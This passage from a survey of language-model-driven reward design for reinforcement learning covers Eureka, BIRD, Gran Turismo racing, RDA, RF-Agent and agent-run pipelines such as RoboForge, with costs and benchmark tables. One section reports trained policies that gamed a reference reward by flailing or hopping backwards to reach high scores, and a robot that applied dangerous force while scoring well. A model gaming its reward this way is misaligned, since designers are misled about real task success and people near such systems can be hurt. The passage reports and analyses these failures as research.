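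Another experiment fixed the total number of candidates and varied how many were written in each round. With 80 candidates on ten Meta-World tasks, writing all of them at once without feedback worked about as well as writing them in ten rounds of eight, where later rounds used earlier results. With only 16 candidates, the number of rounds made little difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three.

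The share of generated rewards that work well may explain this. If one in ten works well, 16 independent attempts have an 81 per cent chance of including a good one, and 80 attempts almost certainly include one. If only one in 500 works, all 80 will probably fail, and the search needs feedback to make progress. Writing every candidate at once also saves time on the easier tasks, because all the policies can train in parallel.

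### Terms and weights in Gran Turismo

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025; a different Ma from Eureka's) provides further evidence that weights are a large part of the problem. It describes an attempt to match GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman program for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over time, while the new system received only a short instruction to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship.

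In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained policies with five of them. A vision-language model compared the policies in pairs, and a person commented on the winner. The researchers ran this search ten times. All ten final policies met the limits on collisions and leaving the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model's comments replaced the person's, only three of ten met the limits and one beat GT Sophy.

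The researchers then adjusted only the weights of each reward from these searches to match the best one as closely as possible. On a varied set of recorded races, the average correlation with the best reward rose to nearly 1. The language model had apparently found suitable terms repeatedly but often given them poor weights.

This does not prove that the adjusted rewards would train good drivers. The researchers compared scores on recorded races and did not train new policies, and a small difference in reward can change which behaviour is best. They also needed the best reward as a target, which a designer doesn't have at the start. A conventional search program such as DEHB could look for the weights without a target, but it would have to train policies to test them.

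R*, another method in BIRD, avoids extra training runs by using recorded behaviour to fit the numbers in each reward to preferences. It did not consistently outperform the other methods, so this kind of fitting may not be enough.

### Saving training runs

These methods save the designer many hours of writing and revising code, but they can use more training than a person would. BIRD used about 2,200 H200 GPU-hours for 93 searches on two humanoid tasks. That is about 24 GPU-hours per search, which costs about $70 at the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier. Across the whole benchmark, the language model processed an average of roughly 1.5 million tokens per search.

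In Gran Turismo, one full training run takes about ten days on an A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues shortened the runs during the search to a fifth of that length. Training four rounds of five policies would still occupy one such set of machines for about 40 days, not counting the final training.

Rejecting a bad reward before training saves the compute that a run would use. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses a program to check the format of the reward code, then a second language model to review whether the code is complete and uses the simulator correctly. These checks can catch broken code, but all eight button rewards would presumably have passed them.

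Judging a reward's quality before training is harder. CARD checks whether a new reward gives stored successful attempts a higher score than failed ones. The Gran Turismo system similarly used the trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues to keep the five rewards that agreed best with earlier preferences. But this filter predicted training results reliably only after about 100 preferences, and a search collected ten per round. BIRD tested whether each reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour, and this check rejected none of about 600 candidates.

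Stopping runs early looks more promising. In two otherwise identical BIRD configurations, ending a run when the policy stopped improving on the reward it was trained with cut training from 24.8 to 10.7 million steps. The average success rate was higher with early stopping, but with only three seeds the difference may be due to chance.

A reward search can also start each training run from the best policy so far instead of from scratch. When RDA added this to Eureka, the average success rate on two tasks rose only from 50 to 55 per cent, and BIRD found no clear benefit. Starting from a trained policy also makes the final reward harder to judge, since a reward that improves a trained policy may not train a new one.

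Other methods try to learn more from each run. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards tried so far in a tree, in which each reward branches into its revisions. To choose where to continue, the search follows the branches with the highest value of

Q + λ(√(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N) + v)

Q reflects how well a reward and its descendants have performed, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. N_parent is the same count for the reward one level up. The square root is an exploration bonus like the ones described earlier. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of the reward's potential, and λ shrinks during the search, so later choices depend more on results. The model may then add or remove a term, change the weights, reuse parts of a successful reward, reason from the history of the branch, or try something deliberately different.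 The search keeps history that Eureka would mostly have discarded, but it still requires training a policy for each new branch.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward terms instead of whole rewards, so a useful term can be kept when the rest of a reward fails. It gives each term credit based on the language model's judgement and on how closely the term's value followed the task metric during training. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the search returns to the earlier set of terms. On 17 tasks, this method beat the strongest earlier methods by 25.2 per cent in locomotion and 6.6 per cent in manipulation. However, the credit can be misleading, because a bonus for finishing a task follows success perfectly but may do nothing to help an agent succeed for the first time.

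*R²E* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) divides reward writing among three roles. One proposes unusual rewards, one makes cautious corrections, and one combines the best reward so far with another chosen at random from the top five. Each round still trains 16 candidates. The table shows average scores on the paper's first group of tasks, scaled so that a sparse reward scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. The second column leaves out the task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

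| Method | Six tasks | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

R²E leads in both columns, but its advantage over Eureka falls from 71 to 21 per cent without the cabinet task. The human reward scored only 0.12 on that task, so a policy that always succeeded counted as eight times as good as the human result and dominated the average. This is one reason a large published gain may shrink on other tasks.

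### Rewards for language-model reasoning

The same kind of search can design rewards for language models. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, started with three rewards for correct answers and formatting. They had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 more, in five rounds of ten, and tested each one by training a 3-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic for 500 steps. The search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics processor, or 48 minutes per reward.

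The researchers ranked the rewards by F1, a score that rises with the share of correct answers. The original three rewards gave 0.609, and the best combination gave 0.795, with 66 per cent of answers correct. If accuracy and F1 are related in the same way for the original rewards, about 44 per cent of answers were correct with those.

This is a large gain, but the researchers ranked all 50 rewards on the test questions and used the results in the next round. With 1,319 questions, picking the highest-scoring of 50 equally good rewards would inflate the accuracy by about 3 percentage points by chance. That is far too little to explain the improvement, but some of the winning rewards may suit these questions better than new ones.

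Adding five randomly chosen generated rewards reduced F1 to 0.047, so a poor choice of rewards can ruin training. The experiment shows the value of choosing rewards by their results, but Ahmadi and colleagues take it as evidence that the feedback between rounds produced the gain. The average score rose only from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, so most of the benefit may have come from testing many rewards and keeping the best.

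### Replacing the task metric with a judge

Eureka can rank its candidates only if someone has already written a task metric. Even in BIRD, the methods that use a metric ranked policies by the human-written reference reward on 11 of the 21 tasks. On those tasks, the automated search for a new reward still depended on one that an expert had already written.

RDA, the method that ERA-U builds on, removes this requirement. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model divides the instruction into smaller steps. After training, the model examines recordings of each policy, scores every step between 0 and 1, and explains what went wrong. The search keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises the code and the list of steps.

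In one task, a humanoid has to push a package with its hands. An early policy delivered the package by leaning the humanoid's torso on it. Judged by success alone, the task would have counted as solved, but the judge gave the hand-contact step only 0.5. The revised reward multiplied the points for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so pushing with one hand or none earned nothing. Over five rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

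The table gives average results on 12 robot arm tasks and four humanoid tasks. Alignment is a second vision-language model's rating of how well the behaviour matches the instruction.

| Reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

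RDA's main advantage over Eureka is in alignment, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA succeeds less often on some tasks. A vision-language model also produced the alignment ratings, so the two models may make the same mistakes. Better judgement didn't remove the need for training runs. On two tasks, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight increased the success rate from 20 to 100 per cent.

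Vision-language models seem to judge better when they receive measurements as well as video. In Gran Turismo, the model agreed with people on 74 per cent of comparisons when it had both, and on 63 per cent when it had only video. People agreed with each other on 79 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

BIRD found that Claude Opus 5 judged poor policies about as accurately as people did, but its average error almost doubled on good ones, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's error stayed near 0.23. If this holds generally, the judge becomes less useful as the search approaches a good policy.

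### High scores and strange movements

A reliable metric can still reward the wrong behaviour. Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it moved naturally. Of 67 humanoid clips, nine exceeded 75 per cent of the reference reward's target score. The raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing instead of walking or crawling.

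The reference reward was at least partly at fault. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned similar scores. Any search that ranks policies by this reward will favour such behaviour if it arises during training.

The problem was less common in the study as a whole. The raters considered the task complete or nearly complete in 75 clips, and only 11 of these looked clearly unnatural to them. They agreed less about naturalness than about completion. They also wrote the study, so their views may not represent other people's.

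Some failures are more serious than an odd gait. One simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's arm but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see in a video, so a person or a vision-language model would need the measurement to notice the danger.

### Agents that run the whole loop

In Eureka, a fixed program controls when to train, compare and revise. Newer systems leave more of these decisions to an AI agent. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), the agent chooses how many rewards to test in each attempt, within a limit on the total. Each candidate requires one training run, and the system accepts an attempt only if it raises the task score. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes agents that also edit the training code, launch experiments and diagnose failures from the logs. In one project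 on four-legged robots, however, people still directed each round of research.

In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-6 Astra control of the whole process. The agent first turns a description of a behaviour into a *reference motion*, a sequence of poses for the robot to imitate. It then sets up a reward for following that motion, trains a policy and inspects the result. If the policy fails, the agent revises the motion, the reward or both, and trains again from scratch. Their system, RoboForge, allows at most three training runs per task, compared with 40 in BIRD and 80 in one Eureka search.

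Changing the motion can solve problems that adjusting reward weights cannot. For a high-stepping walk, the agent first chose a gait that lifted two feet at once, and the robot's rear legs kept collapsing. The agent then switched to lifting one foot at a time while shifting the body's weight, which still met the instruction but was easier to learn. The agent revised its motion in 11 of 19 tasks.

In a study with 57 participants, RoboForge's policies received an average rating of 3.97, compared with 3.60 for policies trained on the first motion without revision and 2.10 for a method that revised only rewards. The rewards-only method was inspired by Eureka but may not have searched as widely, so its low rating is weak evidence against Eureka itself. Li and colleagues also let the same agent solve the tasks without their procedure. The agent introduced reference motions on its own in 16 of the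 19 tasks but received a rating of only 3.61, so the procedure still helped.

A reference motion is most useful when the designer wants a particular movement. It would help less with a task like racing, where the best behaviour is unknown and depends on opponents. In this project, people still wrote the task descriptions, rated the final policies, and corrected the remaining mechanical faults in an agent-designed gorilla robot before building it. The robot walked and waved with policies trained entirely in simulation.
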